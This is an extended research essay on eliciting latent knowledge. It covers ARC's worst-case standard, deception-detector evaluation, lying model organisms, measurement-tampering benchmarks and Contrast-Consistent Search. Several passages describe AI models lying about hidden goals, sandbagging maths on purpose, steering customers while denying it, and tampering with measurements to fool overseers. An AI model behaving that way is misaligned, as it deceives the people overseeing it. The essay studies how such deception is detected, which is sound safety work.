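The worst-case standard requires a method to work in every plausible case, so no number of successes on ordinary cases can show that a method meets it, though a single failure shows that it doesn't. A method that fails on a simple model with easy questions therefore fails the strict problem too, if that problem includes the simple model. This is why ARC could learn from imaginary predictors that reason with tidy Bayes nets. Christiano and colleagues thought it would be strange for a reporter to work on realistic predictors but fail on such a tidy one, because they expected the messiness of real networks to make honesty harder to train, if anything.

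In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris compares planning for the worst case with cryptography. The inventors of public-key cryptography assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message. A method that keeps messages private under this assumption also works in the usual case, when nobody is listening. Testing a method only when nobody was listening would not have shown that it could withstand an eavesdropper.

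However, a failed experiment does not always count against a method in the strict sense. The model may not know the answer, in which case there is nothing to elicit and the standard does not apply. The question may be ambiguous, or the experimenter's label may be wrong. The test model may also be too weak or too damaged to understand the question, whereas ARC requires a breaker to argue that the model understands it.

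A failure may also rule out less than it seems to. If a probe that reads one layer of a network misses a lie, a probe that reads many layers might still have caught it. ARC's game allows for this by having the breaker first try to defeat a whole family of strategies at once. If that is difficult, the builder has to specify one of them in more detail.

### How much the worst case matters in practice

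ARC conceded in its prize announcement that the situations in its counterexamples ["may or may not come up in practice"]. The main argument for settling for average-case success is that these situations may not come up. Developers will use the models that training produces, and a method that works on those models is good enough even if someone can imagine a model on which it would fail.

Shlegeris accepts part of this argument. He separates several reasons for assuming the worst, which he thinks alignment researchers often confuse. One is that something is searching for a way past one's defences. If ten clever people check a hostile AI's plans for hidden traps, the AI will probably find a trap that they miss, however rare such traps are among all possible plans. Gradient descent, by contrast, is not a search for a hostile AI. If half of the models it might find are safe, there is an even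 chance of getting a safe one. The risk at that stage therefore depends on how common bad models are, not merely on whether any exist.

The SmartVault involves both situations. Training selects the reporter without searching for a dishonest one, although mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. So it is reasonable to ask how often training produces an honest reporter, and experiments can help answer that. But once the reporter is in use, the vault searches through huge numbers of plans and keeps the one that looks best.

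Suppose the reporter wrongly calls the diamond safe for only one plan in 10,000, and the search considers a million plans. About 100 of them would lose the diamond and still pass the check. If it is easier to fake a safe diamond than to protect a real one, the search may well select one of those 100, even though the reporter is 99.99% accurate on randomly chosen plans. This is the strongest reply to the argument from practice, and it depends on how hard the system searches. The problem is much smaller for a reporter that answers occasional questions about plans written by people.

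Rare failures can also matter without any search. Shlegeris gives the example of a terrorist who joins the people labelling an AI's training data. He thinks this disaster is unlikely, but guesses that a hundred others are about as plausible. If each of a hundred independent disasters had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 63%. The same arithmetic applies to developers who repeat a fairly safe training run a hundred times. If one failure would be catastrophic, even a small probability of it may be too high.

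Other reasons concern where to direct effort rather than what to expect. Suppose the chance of success, *p*, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as research advances. A little extra progress then raises *p* in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%. Shlegeris concludes that people who think disaster unlikely should work on scenarios somewhat worse than they expect, while pessimists should work on better ones. This argument gives some researchers a reason to work on hard cases, but not on the hardest case imaginable, where extra work might achieve almost nothing.

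The main drawback of worst-case reasoning is that it can turn a difficult problem into an impossible one. In machine learning, no method can predict well in every conceivable world, because the data so far are always compatible with a world in which the pattern changes tomorrow. ARC's standard is less demanding, because it covers only plausible predictors and requires the reporter to pass on what the predictor has worked out, not to discover the truth independently. It may still be unattainable. Friedl and colleagues have proved that training on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty.

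Some standards fall between average and worst-case performance. Engineers who run websites, for example, often track the slowest 1% of responses as well as the average. The equivalent for the 1,000 vault scenes would be to score the hardest ten separately, and the human simulator would get all ten wrong. This would reveal failures that barely affect the average, but only if the test contains such cases and the experimenter can recognise them.

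### Whether anyone can label the important cases

Even an average-case score requires someone to know *a*(*M*, *s*, *q*), the answer that the model knows. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers often lack this information. They focus on strategic deception, where an AI systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. To test a detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues think that researchers do not yet have such examples.

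It is hard to tell whether a model is deceiving strategically or only by reflex. A stick insect fools predators without intending to. Likewise, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only to respond to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A model that lies may also be playing a role. In one honesty test, the prompt casts the model as a US Secret Service agent who guards a secure facility and must tell the president whether anyone has breached it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the president, but it also described its own ramrod-straight posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When asked who was likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

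A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, it kept to that identity under most questioning. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. An experimenter who labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie, because Gemini normally knows what it is, might be scoring a sincere answer as deceptive.

Researchers often try to avoid these problems by building a model with a known secret or flaw, called a *model organism*. Smith and colleagues began their project hoping this would work, but came to doubt it. Ordinary fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrow set of examples, changes what a model does but may not change its beliefs. There are ways to implant a belief, but checking whether the model has really adopted it is as hard as checking any other belief. And if researchers train the model to hide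 the belief well, they lose the behaviour that would have revealed it. Smith and colleagues see some promise in secrets that affect other behaviour, such as the user's gender in the models of Cywiński and colleagues.

Perhaps detectors that work on simple lies will also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues do not deny this, but they object that nobody can currently test it, and that developers would need evidence that it is true before taking a step as drastic as pausing a deployment because a detector had raised an alarm. Success would also depend on different lies having something in common inside the model, and they may not. Similarly, a chess program may often play discovered attacks, where one piece moves out of the way of another's attack, without any internal feature that represents them. Each move may simply result from the program's search.

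Not all of this carries over to ELK. Asking a predictor about a diamond does not require a theory of its intentions, so the distinction between strategy and reflex matters less. But an experimenter still has to establish what the model believes. A mistake there can make a method look much better or worse than it is, which weakens inferences from both success and failure.

### Do results on test models carry over?

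In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to build test models whose beliefs they could verify. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. They examined seven families of existing test models and found limited evidence that most of them were lying in this sense. For example, Cywiński and colleagues had trained models to treat every user as female, but one of these models assumed the user was male 23% of the time in unfamiliar situations.

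Cooney and colleagues' 13 test models write out the hidden belief in their chain of thought, the reasoning that precedes an answer, and then deny it in the answer. The researchers also tested whether models act on the belief in new settings. For example, a model that believes its user is a woman should use the feminine form of the verb when it translates "I went to the bakery" into French. The better of the two base models acted on the planted gender in 78% of such tests.

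Cooney and colleagues then tried lie detectors that had worked well on models prompted to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.50. The human simulator in the vault example would also score 0.50, averaged across tampered and untampered scenes. Two probes fell from 0.85 to 0.52 and from 0.81 to 0.65. A method based on the probabilities of the model's answers to unrelated questions fell from 0.85 to 0.50. Another AI that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected the lies partly because the chain of thought revealed them.

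A good average on prompted lies thus did not carry over even to another kind of lie that researchers had made themselves. The drop has more than one cause. When Cooney and colleagues gave ordinary models the gender secret through a prompt, the better probe still scored 0.85, so the training seems to have caused its drop. The other two detectors already did badly on the prompted version, which suggests that they are poor at detecting this type of secret however the model acquired it.

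Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will be useful alongside other tools, which requires only a moderate signal. The strong hope is that they will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal *G*" with at least 95% confidence. They judge that current methods fall well short of the strong hope. ARC's standard is higher still, since it covers every plausible model and allows no residual error.

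They also identify a circularity. To show that a test model is lying, researchers must somehow detect what it really believes, so they can only build test models whose lies are detectable in at least one setting. A model that hid its knowledge in every setting could not enter the test set with a trustworthy label. This means *D* systematically leaves out the worst cases, including models close to the kind ARC worried about.

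The way researchers plant a behaviour matters too. *AuditBench* (2026) compares auditing tools on models that differ in their hidden behaviours and in how they were trained, because the tools' effectiveness may depend on both. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of training by giving each group of small models the same harmless quirk in seven ways. One group learned false facts about baking cakes, another came to favour Italian food, and a third mentioned submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. Within each group, most models showed the quirk about equally often.

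Four techniques for reading activations gave very different results depending on how a model was trained to have a quirk, and no simple pattern held across quirks and techniques. Models that acquired the quirk during a realistic version of their original training were often harder to read than those that acquired it in a separate step afterwards. Models that learned it by imitating another model's output were usually harder still. Tests on the usual kind of model organism may therefore overstate how well the techniques would work on a flaw that arose naturally.

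Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that test models can also make a method look less effective than it is. They examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to apply a hidden rule, for instance about whether to buy a car. The training had damaged the models' ability to converse, and some could answer "yes" or "no" but not explain why. Wang and colleagues retrained them with a gentler method. The logit lens, which the Taboo study also used, then improved most on the models that recovered the most general ability. Across 19 of the models from the *Lottery* suite, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

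Unrealistic training can make a secret too easy to find, and damage from training can make it too hard, so a researcher cannot correct for both by discounting every result slightly. These studies used small models, and the second relies on correlations, but they do show that a score on one set of test models partly reflects how those models were made.

More recent results are better for probes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 conversations in which the lies contradict either something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. They then tested the probes on lies that nobody could identify from the text, because the same denial of a hidden goal was true for one model and false for another. Seven of the eight test models came from Cooney and colleagues.

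The measure was the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, for which guessing gives 50%. On five of the eight models, the probes scored between 90% and 99.7%. These probes read several layers at once and had far more varied training data than the earlier ones, so the poor results a few months before were evidence against particular probes rather than against probing in general. The test may have been fairly easy, though, because asking the model whether it had answered truthfully, and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", did about as well on the typical model.

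The probe clearly failed only on a model trained to do badly at maths on purpose, where it scored 63%. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not have believed it had this goal when they asked. The score rose to 93% after they added an example of the model's deliberate underperformance to the conversation. If they are right, the label was wrong and the failure does not count against the probe. But part of their evidence comes from a second tool that reads beliefs from activations, so it has the circularity problem that Cooney and colleagues describe. A researcher who could explain every failure this way would never have to accept that a method had failed.

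Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth model themselves. It steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaves normally with users of the free service, and it tells both groups that it has no hidden goal. At a false alarm rate of 2% on honest answers, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials to business customers but only 2% of the denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the version free users meet in some sense "believes" it has no such goal. Under ARC's definition, there might then be no latent knowledge to report, but an inspector who tested only the free service would still have approved a model that misleads business customers.

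## Whether easier versions brought in machine-learning researchers

The case for loosening ELK depends on a chain of four claims. Researchers can test an easier problem on existing models. The resulting test scores give them something to publish. Their papers attract other researchers, some of whom would otherwise have worked on something else. Finally, the newcomers produce methods or findings that help with the strict problem.

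Two experimental papers from 2023 are good tests of this chain of claims because both drew directly on ARC's report and released their data. They support the first two claims well. The evidence that they brought in new people is thin, and they made a small contribution to the strict problem.

### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Alex Mallen, Madeline Brumley, Julia Kharchenko and Nora Belrose built models that can answer a question correctly but sometimes give a wrong answer. They took eight open language models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, and fine-tuned a separate copy of each on each of 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers, producing 96 models. Each model learns to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" appears.

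Bob's mistakes follow rules. When adding, he increases the first digit of the correct sum by one, so he accepts 34 + 25 = 69 and rejects 59. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he answers based on whether it is in the eastern one. He credits a book to anyone who shares the author's first name. A model could apply some of these rules without working out the true answer, so nobody could be sure in advance that the true answer could still be read from its activations when it answered as Bob.

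Mallen and colleagues also sorted the examples in each dataset by difficulty and called the easiest quarter "easy" and the hardest quarter "hard". They measured difficulty by the size of the numbers for arithmetic, population for cities, and the number of reader ratings for books. For three datasets of language questions, they used the errors of other models.

They then trained probes in some contexts and tested them in others. In the most demanding test, a probe trained only on Alice's easy questions had to find the true answers to Bob's hard ones. This imitates an overseer who can label only simple cases, where the model is honest, but needs the truth in difficult cases, where it may not be. The design is a form of "sandwiching", in which a method may use labels only from people or models less capable than the one under study, while experts supply the answers for scoring. Small open models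 were enough to run this test, so the first link in the chain clearly holds.

### What 89%, 75% and 0.95 measure

Mallen and colleagues score probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

Their two headline percentages are shares of a gap in AUROC. The floor is the score, measured against the truth, of a probe that has learned to reproduce Bob's answers in Bob's contexts. The ceiling is the score of a probe that has learned the true answers in Alice's contexts. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

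(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

When probes trained on Alice's easy questions were tested on Bob's hard ones, the average AUROC was 0.53 for the floor, 0.87 for the ceiling and 0.79 for the best probe. The best probe therefore closed 0.26 of the 0.34 gap between floor and ceiling, or about 76%; the paper reports 75%, and rounding explains the difference. The 89% figure comes from a test without the jump in difficulty and corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85. Both percentages measure how much of the gap the probe closed, not the share of questions it answered correctly.

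The same type of probe did best in both tests. For each question, the researchers recorded the model's activations with each of the two possible answers added to the prompt. They then fitted the probe, a classifier, to the combined activations.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. In the harder test, this probe recovered 92% of the gap for hemispheres and for the sentiment of product reviews, but only 49% for subtraction and 40% for science questions. For capital cities it scored minus 103%. The models had barely learned Bob's mistake there, so the floor (0.89) and the ceiling (0.93) were close together, and dividing by such a small gap greatly exaggerates a slight shortfall. The measure also fails for book authors. Mallen and colleagues therefore average the AUROC values before calculating the percentage. They leave out the twelfth dataset, on city populations, because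 all its easy examples had the same answer.

The third headline figure, 0.95, comes from *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which flags outputs that a model seems to have produced for a different internal reason than usual. It does not try to recover the right answer. Mallen and colleagues put a probe on every layer and collected the scores for each question in a list **x**. From Alice's easy questions they calculated the average list **μ** and a matrix Σ that describes how scores at different layers vary together. The alarm score for a new question is its distance from normal,

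√((**x** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)).

The best detectors gave a hard question for Bob a higher alarm score than a hard question for Alice 95% of the time. This is impressive because they had never seen an example of Bob. But an alarm indicates only that the context is Bob's, not that the answer is wrong, and Bob is often right. A detector might also react only to the name in the prompt. It probably reacts to more than that, because the best detectors scored only 75% to 90% on the three datasets where the models behaved much the same for both people.

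### Reading the truth or reading the output

Alice's answers are correct, so a probe trained on them could learn to track either the truth or what the model is about to output. This is a mild version of ARC's problem, in which the direct translator and the human simulator fit the training data equally well. The quirky models let researchers see whether the probe learned to track the truth or the model's output.

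In the middle layers, probes mostly gave the true answer when Bob's name appeared, but in later layers they sometimes gave Bob's answer instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe's advantage over guessing was at least 95% of its maximum. An overseer could apply this rule without any labels from Bob's contexts. But they proposed the rule partly because their own results showed that middle layers generalise better, and an overseer facing the strict problem would have no such results.

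They also tested Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the unlabelled method that had given many researchers an early way into the subject. It recovered 54% of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy questions. Its supposed advantage is that it can also learn from questions nobody can label, but it recovered only 15% when trained on all the examples. But CCS rarely picked up Bob's answers by mistake. When it worked in training, it usually worked for Bob too, whereas probes trained with labels were less predictable. Mallen and colleagues suggest looking for a method with both this tendency and the accuracy of supervised training. Someone can begin a project from that suggestion and use the scores to check whether it worked, which is how the second link is supposed to operate.

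### Four tests of tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) stayed closer to ARC's story. In its main dataset, the vault is a list in a short Python program. The list at first contains an object called "Diamond", and code written for a protector and a robber then changes it. Three measurements follow: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and the text the vault prints when the program displays it.

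The robber may replace the diamond with an equally hard rock, while other code makes the shine measurement and the printed text look right. All three measurements then indicate that the diamond is there, although it is gone. Roger and colleagues call this a "fake positive", and use "real positive" when the measurements look good and the diamond is there.

A detector learns from trusted examples, where the measurements always match the truth, and untrusted examples, where they may not and the detector gets no true labels. The diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples, and a tenth of the untrusted ones are fake positives. A detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. The other datasets have the same structure.

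| Dataset | What the detector has to decide | Measurements | Trusted examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the diamond is still in the list | Shine, hardness, printed text | Programs made only from 29 simple templates | Four methods beat the baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story will reach a profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transactions | Stories in simple language from a narrower set of prompts | Three methods beat the baselines but stay far below the ceiling |
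| Text properties | Whether a text meets the last condition on a list | Whether a rewritten text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Rewriting instructions without the closest imitations of those properties | Two methods beat the baselines but stay below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | Whether a program does what its description asks | Results of five to ten test cases | Functions of four lines or fewer | No method beats the simplest baselines |

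Before looking for tampering, the researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, including the misleading ones. They hoped that to do this the model, like the SmartVault's predictor, would have to represent the tampering. One baseline was a detector trained only on trusted examples. Another was based on the assumption that the predictor would be more confident about real positives than fake ones.

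The most successful of the new methods uses failed attempts at tampering. If one measurement indicates a diamond and the other two don't, something has probably interfered. The method trains a probe to distinguish these inconsistent examples from trusted ones, in the hope that it will also recognise tampering that fooled every measurement. Another method trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the expectation that the fake positives will look stranger. A third deletes the direction in the activations that carries the combined measurement, so that a probe trained on trusted data must use another signal.

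### How far the detectors fell short

With a small model of 350 million parameters, the probe for evidence of tampering scored 0.93 on the diamond dataset and the probe for strangeness scored 0.91. The ceiling was the score of a detector trained on the true labels. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how close the methods came to it. In one passage they say every method fell well short, but in their results table and discussion the best ones come close. The methods clearly improved on the baselines, but it is uncertain how much room for improvement remained.

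The results on the stories were less ambiguous. The detector with true labels was almost perfect, no other method came near it, and some baselines ranked fake positives above real ones. On function correctness, the new methods did no better than the baselines, which Roger and colleagues attribute mainly to how hard the task was for the models. A model that cannot tell whether a function is correct has little knowledge to elicit. These models were poor at predicting test results, with an AUROC of 0.77, and training on the true labels did not make them good at judging the programs either.

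The good scores for the diamond also call for some caution. In one check, the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters. The model's score for predicting the combined measurement fell only from 0.96 to 0.94, and the detectors scored about the same. The model had apparently learned patterns in the generated programs and made little use of any knowledge of Python. ARC's predictor, by contrast, has detailed knowledge of how the theft happened.

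### Which strict conditions survived

Roger and colleagues' stated target was "average-case narrow ELK", which keeps ARC's restriction to straightforward questions but sets a much lower standard of reliability than ARC's. They argued that detecting tampering would meet this target in nearly all cases where people could measure the outcome reliably if nobody tampered. They also had a reason to tolerate some errors, because developers who catch tampering during training can penalise it and so reduce it over time.

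Within that target, they took some care over ARC's other conditions. They put no examples of tampering in the trusted set, because real overseers might be unable to recognise tampering or produce convincing examples of it. They also chose not to simply ask a chatbot about the diamond, although a capable one would do well on at least some of their datasets, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, supplied the "true" labels for the stories. They expected prompting to fail when a model knows more than people do. Human writing contains many examples of what people think about diamonds in vaults but no answers that required superhuman understanding, so a prompt would probably bring out the human opinion. They tried to preserve this problem, known as the human simulator, by training smaller models to predict measurements.

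Roger and colleagues dropped the search for deceptive plans from the problem. They wrote the tampering themselves and then fixed the examples, so their datasets contain no tampering that adapts to get past a detector. They also relied on two features of tampering that hidden knowledge in general need not have: a failed attempt may leave evidence behind, and honest measurements may agree for the same reason in trusted and untrusted cases. Only the diamond and story datasets have both features, and the diamond dataset has the first in a less realistic form. ARC's breaker would only need to describe an AI whose failed attempts leave no trace, and Roger and colleagues accept that such tampering may exist.

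Mallen and colleagues kept two difficulties, generalizing from easy questions to hard ones and from honest contexts to dishonest ones. But their test assumes that the model really tracks the truth on questions people can check. They point out that a model might instead use the same unreliable mechanism for every question, one that gives wrong answers only where nobody can check. They left this case, which is essentially ARC's human simulator, to later work.

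### Who took up the work

If easier problems attract researchers, some authors of these papers should have come from outside alignment. There is little sign of this in the tampering paper, whose five authors all worked at Redwood Research, an alignment organisation. One of them, Buck Shlegeris, had written a paper with Christiano in 2018 about supervising systems more capable than their trainers. Christiano helped devise two of the detection methods, and all three people who wrote ARC's report gave feedback. The benchmark was useful because it let people who already cared about ELK do experiments on it, but it didn't draw them to the problem.

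The quirky-models paper is a better candidate. According to EleutherAI's project page on ELK, the group was building on CCS and took up the problem because it seems to capture a core difficulty in alignment, and because it is risky to simply ask a model what it thinks if the model has learned to deceive. So the group got its motivation from ARC's report and its starting point from CCS, a method that people could run, much as the chain predicts.

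Two of the four authors, Brumley and Kharchenko, were at the University of Washington. Mallen had also studied when to rely on the facts a language model has memorised, a more conventional question in language research. That work found that models answer questions more accurately when the subject's Wikipedia page gets more views, and the quirky-models paper adapts the finding to decide which cities and books make hard questions. Expertise from mainstream machine learning clearly entered ELK research here, but the reason is less certain. Mallen may have become interested in alignment first and chosen ELK afterwards. Funding may also have mattered, since the supporters included Open Philanthropy and two companies.

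The acknowledgements suggest a small community more than an influx of new researchers. Fabien Roger, first author of the tampering paper, commented on the quirky-models paper. Samuel Marks commented on both papers and later worked with Cywiński and colleagues on their study of secret knowledge. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the CCS paper, contributed the intuition behind one of the methods in the tampering paper.

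There is some evidence that the easier versions attracted individual newcomers. Daniels-Koch, who mentions an academic adviser and asks how to improve peer review in machine learning, wrote a series of forum notes on measurement tampering and how it relates to ELK and anomaly detection. One note asked why Redwood, which had built a benchmark for measurement tampering, had stopped working on such topics. Daniels-Koch guessed that Redwood might have lost confidence in the theory, decided that ARC had the subject covered, or found more promise in AI control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it is misaligned. Daniels-Koch argued that the reason mattered because it would affect whether other researchers should take up the work.

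ARC's own contest shows that the strict version of the problem could also attract outsiders, which counts against the claim that only easier versions recruit. The contest's first round drew 25 entrants, while the two experimental papers had nine authors between them. These numbers are not directly comparable, because writing a proposal takes much less work than running experiments and the contest offered prize money.

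The experiments also drew on the contest entries. Mallen and colleagues cite an entry by Victoria Krakovna, Ramana Kumar and Vikrant Varma when they propose that a representation of truth should be useful to the model. Roger and colleagues credit the contest for ideas about further methods, such as watching for predictions that change suddenly once a model becomes powerful enough to notice tampering.

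### What later researchers did with the datasets

Shared data can draw people in even if the original authors were insiders. EleutherAI's *elk-generalization* (2023), the code for the quirky models, had 19 stars (roughly, bookmarks) and 3 forks (copies that other people make to work on) in late April 2024. These numbers are low, but the paper had been out for only about four months, and people can download code without starring or forking it.

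The tampering benchmark also started slowly. One early user complained that the paper had only two citations and that no forum posts seemed to use the datasets directly. The user thought that submitting it to a machine-learning conference and simplifying some of the tasks would have helped. The text-properties task, for example, is very artificial and very convoluted by its creators' own account. A measurable problem with free data can therefore still fail to attract machine-learning researchers, because they also need to see quickly what the problem is and why it matters to their field.

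By 2026, other papers were citing this work alongside ARC's report. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which trains a second persona inside a model to report on what the model knows, cites ARC's report, CCS and the quirky models within two sentences of its survey of earlier work, as parts of one line of research. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites ARC for the problem and CCS as evidence that models hold more knowledge than they express. These citations show that the name helps authors find and connect related work, but not that anyone changed field because of it.

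Using the same benchmark would be stronger evidence of a shared research programme than citing the same papers. Park and colleagues list the quirky models as one of their three tests, but describe them as a dataset of 1,200 factual questions. The original has 12 datasets, most of them much larger, including arithmetic, sentiment and logical inference. It is unclear from this description which questions Park and colleagues used, so their scores are hard to compare with the earlier ones.

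The work on secret-keeping models suggests that a project can grow without the name "eliciting latent knowledge". *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* had four authors. The follow-up study, which dropped the phrase from its title, had seven, including the original four. The team released its models and code as a public benchmark for "secret elicitation". ELK may still have helped to inspire the first study.

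### What the experiments gave the strict problem

CCS's result on the quirky models counts against the method even in the strict sense, because the models appear to have represented the answers. An ordinary probe that Mallen and colleagues trained on the true answers in Bob's contexts recovered 98% of the gap, so the activations contained the truth. CCS, trained on all the examples without labels, recovered 15%. Anyone hoping to solve the strict problem with CCS in that form would have to explain why it missed so much in such a simple setting.

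The tampering paper connects theory and experiment even more directly. Christiano had suggested in 2022 that untampered measurements agree because they share a cause, such as the diamond being present, while tampered ones agree for some other reason. *Exclusion fine-tuning*, one of the two methods Christiano helped create, is meant to exploit this difference. It leaves part of the untrusted data out of the training for the combined measurement. The prediction should then still depend on the diamond but no longer on signs of tampering.

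Exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.89 on the diamond dataset, but a version trained with only one part of the procedure scored 0.90. From this, Roger and colleagues concluded that the theory, which would have been easy to believe on paper, was unlikely to explain why the method worked. They also drew a possible structure for the predictor that would defeat the method, much as ARC's breaker would have done. The method did not work well on the three other datasets.

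These lessons are useful, but no method from either paper came close to a worst-case solution, and neither team claimed that one did. A forum reply to Daniels-Koch made the related point that an anomaly detector that works in practice because of how neural networks happen to learn would not obviously solve ELK, although the general versions of anomaly detection and ELK might run into similar obstacles.

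Theorists and experimenters also look for different results. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* looks for a strange example in which a model reaches the same output by two different mechanisms that no efficient method can tell apart. It concedes that such an example may not be "interesting to anyone other than theorists", but says that even exotic counterexamples are extremely valuable to ARC. An experimenter who wants a higher benchmark score has little use for such an example. This helps explain why the strict problem attracts few machine-learning researchers and why those who start with an easier version may never need to engage with it.

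### Whether the papers would have appeared anyway

The main rival explanation is that the same papers would have appeared without ARC's phrase, under headings such as "probing" or "truthfulness". By 2023, anyone could download a capable language model and read its activations, and researchers had been training probes for years. Many of them would have wondered whether models represent the truth.

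Several papers support it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark studied how language models represent true and false statements, and Kenneth Li and colleagues altered a model's activations to make it answer more truthfully. Mallen and colleagues cite both papers, and neither has "latent knowledge" in its title. Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, later worked on a neighbouring problem under another name. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained a stronger model on a weak model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems whose work they can't reliably evaluate. That problem is close to ARC's concern, and the paper influenced ELK research in turn, because the quirky-models paper adapted its measure to calculate the share of the gap recovered. Researchers evidently exchanged ideas and methods across these names without difficulty.

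The rival explanation works less well for the tampering paper. Its vault and diamond, and two of its methods, came from ARC's work or from Christiano himself, and it is hard to see how the same paper could have come from ordinary research on probes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), the CCS paper, also cites ARC's report.

But all this is evidence that ARC's problem influenced researchers, not that a looser meaning did. Roger and colleagues gave their easier problem its own name, explained how it related to ELK, and still drew on everything ARC had to offer. Their example suggests that experimenters needed an easier problem far more than they needed to call it ELK. The strongest evidence that the looser meaning attracted researchers is EleutherAI's project, which used the name for all of its work and included people from a university. But there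 is no evidence that those people would have declined the same project if it had been called "probing for truth".

The dates don't show whether easier versions of the problem brought in machine-learning researchers or whether the growing supply of open models did. CCS appeared a year after ARC's report, and EleutherAI created its code repository in September 2023, in a year when new open models were appearing quickly. Either explanation would predict a rise in papers on eliciting latent knowledge at about that time.

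### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Authors' publication records would be a good start. Suppose that 200 people had written papers with ELK in the title or abstract, and that 60 of them (30%) had never published on alignment before. If 30% of the people who wrote similar probing papers without the name were also new to alignment, the name would have made no visible difference. If only 10% were, the name would look more important, though people already drawn to alignment might also be more likely to use its vocabulary. It would then matter whether the newcomers stayed, and whether any of their later work dealt with cases that people cannot check.

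Interviews could establish when authors first heard of ELK and what they would have worked on otherwise, but such memories are unreliable. Project proposals and grant applications would be better evidence because they record how researchers described their aims before they had results. Evidence that researchers began with ARC's report and then looked for something measurable would favour the chain, while evidence that they were already studying probes and added the ELK label only when writing up the work would favour the rival explanation.

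Someone could also count how many entrants to ARC's contest moved into alignment research over the next few years, then do the same for people who first used the quirky-models or tampering code. This would compare how well the strict problem and its easier versions attract people, although the contest's prize money would complicate the result.

A small experiment could measure the effect of the name alone. Organisers of a student research programme could describe the same project as "eliciting latent knowledge", "detecting measurement tampering" or "probing for truth", assign the descriptions at random, and compare how many students apply and what they have studied. Since the project, models and supervisor would be the same, any consistent difference in applications would be due to the wording.

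## Whether papers claimed progress on a problem they did not test

Loosening a term can also do harm. If researchers test a method on questions people can already answer and call this eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), readers may mistake it for progress on questions nobody can check. The paper might claim too much, or readers might make the connection themselves. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) is the best case to examine because other researchers have rerun its experiments and disputed most of the claims about it.

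### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt tried to answer yes-or-no questions from a language model's activations, without using labels or the model's own answers. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They expected few other features inside a model to have this property, so a feature with it would probably represent truth.

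"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" first writes each question out twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It runs the model on both texts and records the activations at the end of each.

The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true, and the last word is the easier difference to find. The researchers normalise the activations to try to remove the last-word difference. Suppose one unit in the network averages 5 on texts that end in "Yes" and 1 on texts that end in "No". The researchers subtract 5 from every value in the first group and 1 from every value in the second, so both groups average zero. A unit that responded only to the last word then carries no information. Because "Yes" is correct about half the time, a difference that depends on truth should remain.

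They then train a probe on these activations. For each question it gives *p*⁺, the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and *p*⁻, the probability that the "No" text is true. Training lowers the average of this loss:

*L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]².

The first part, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second part, the confidence term, penalises the probe unless at least one probability is close to zero.

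| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

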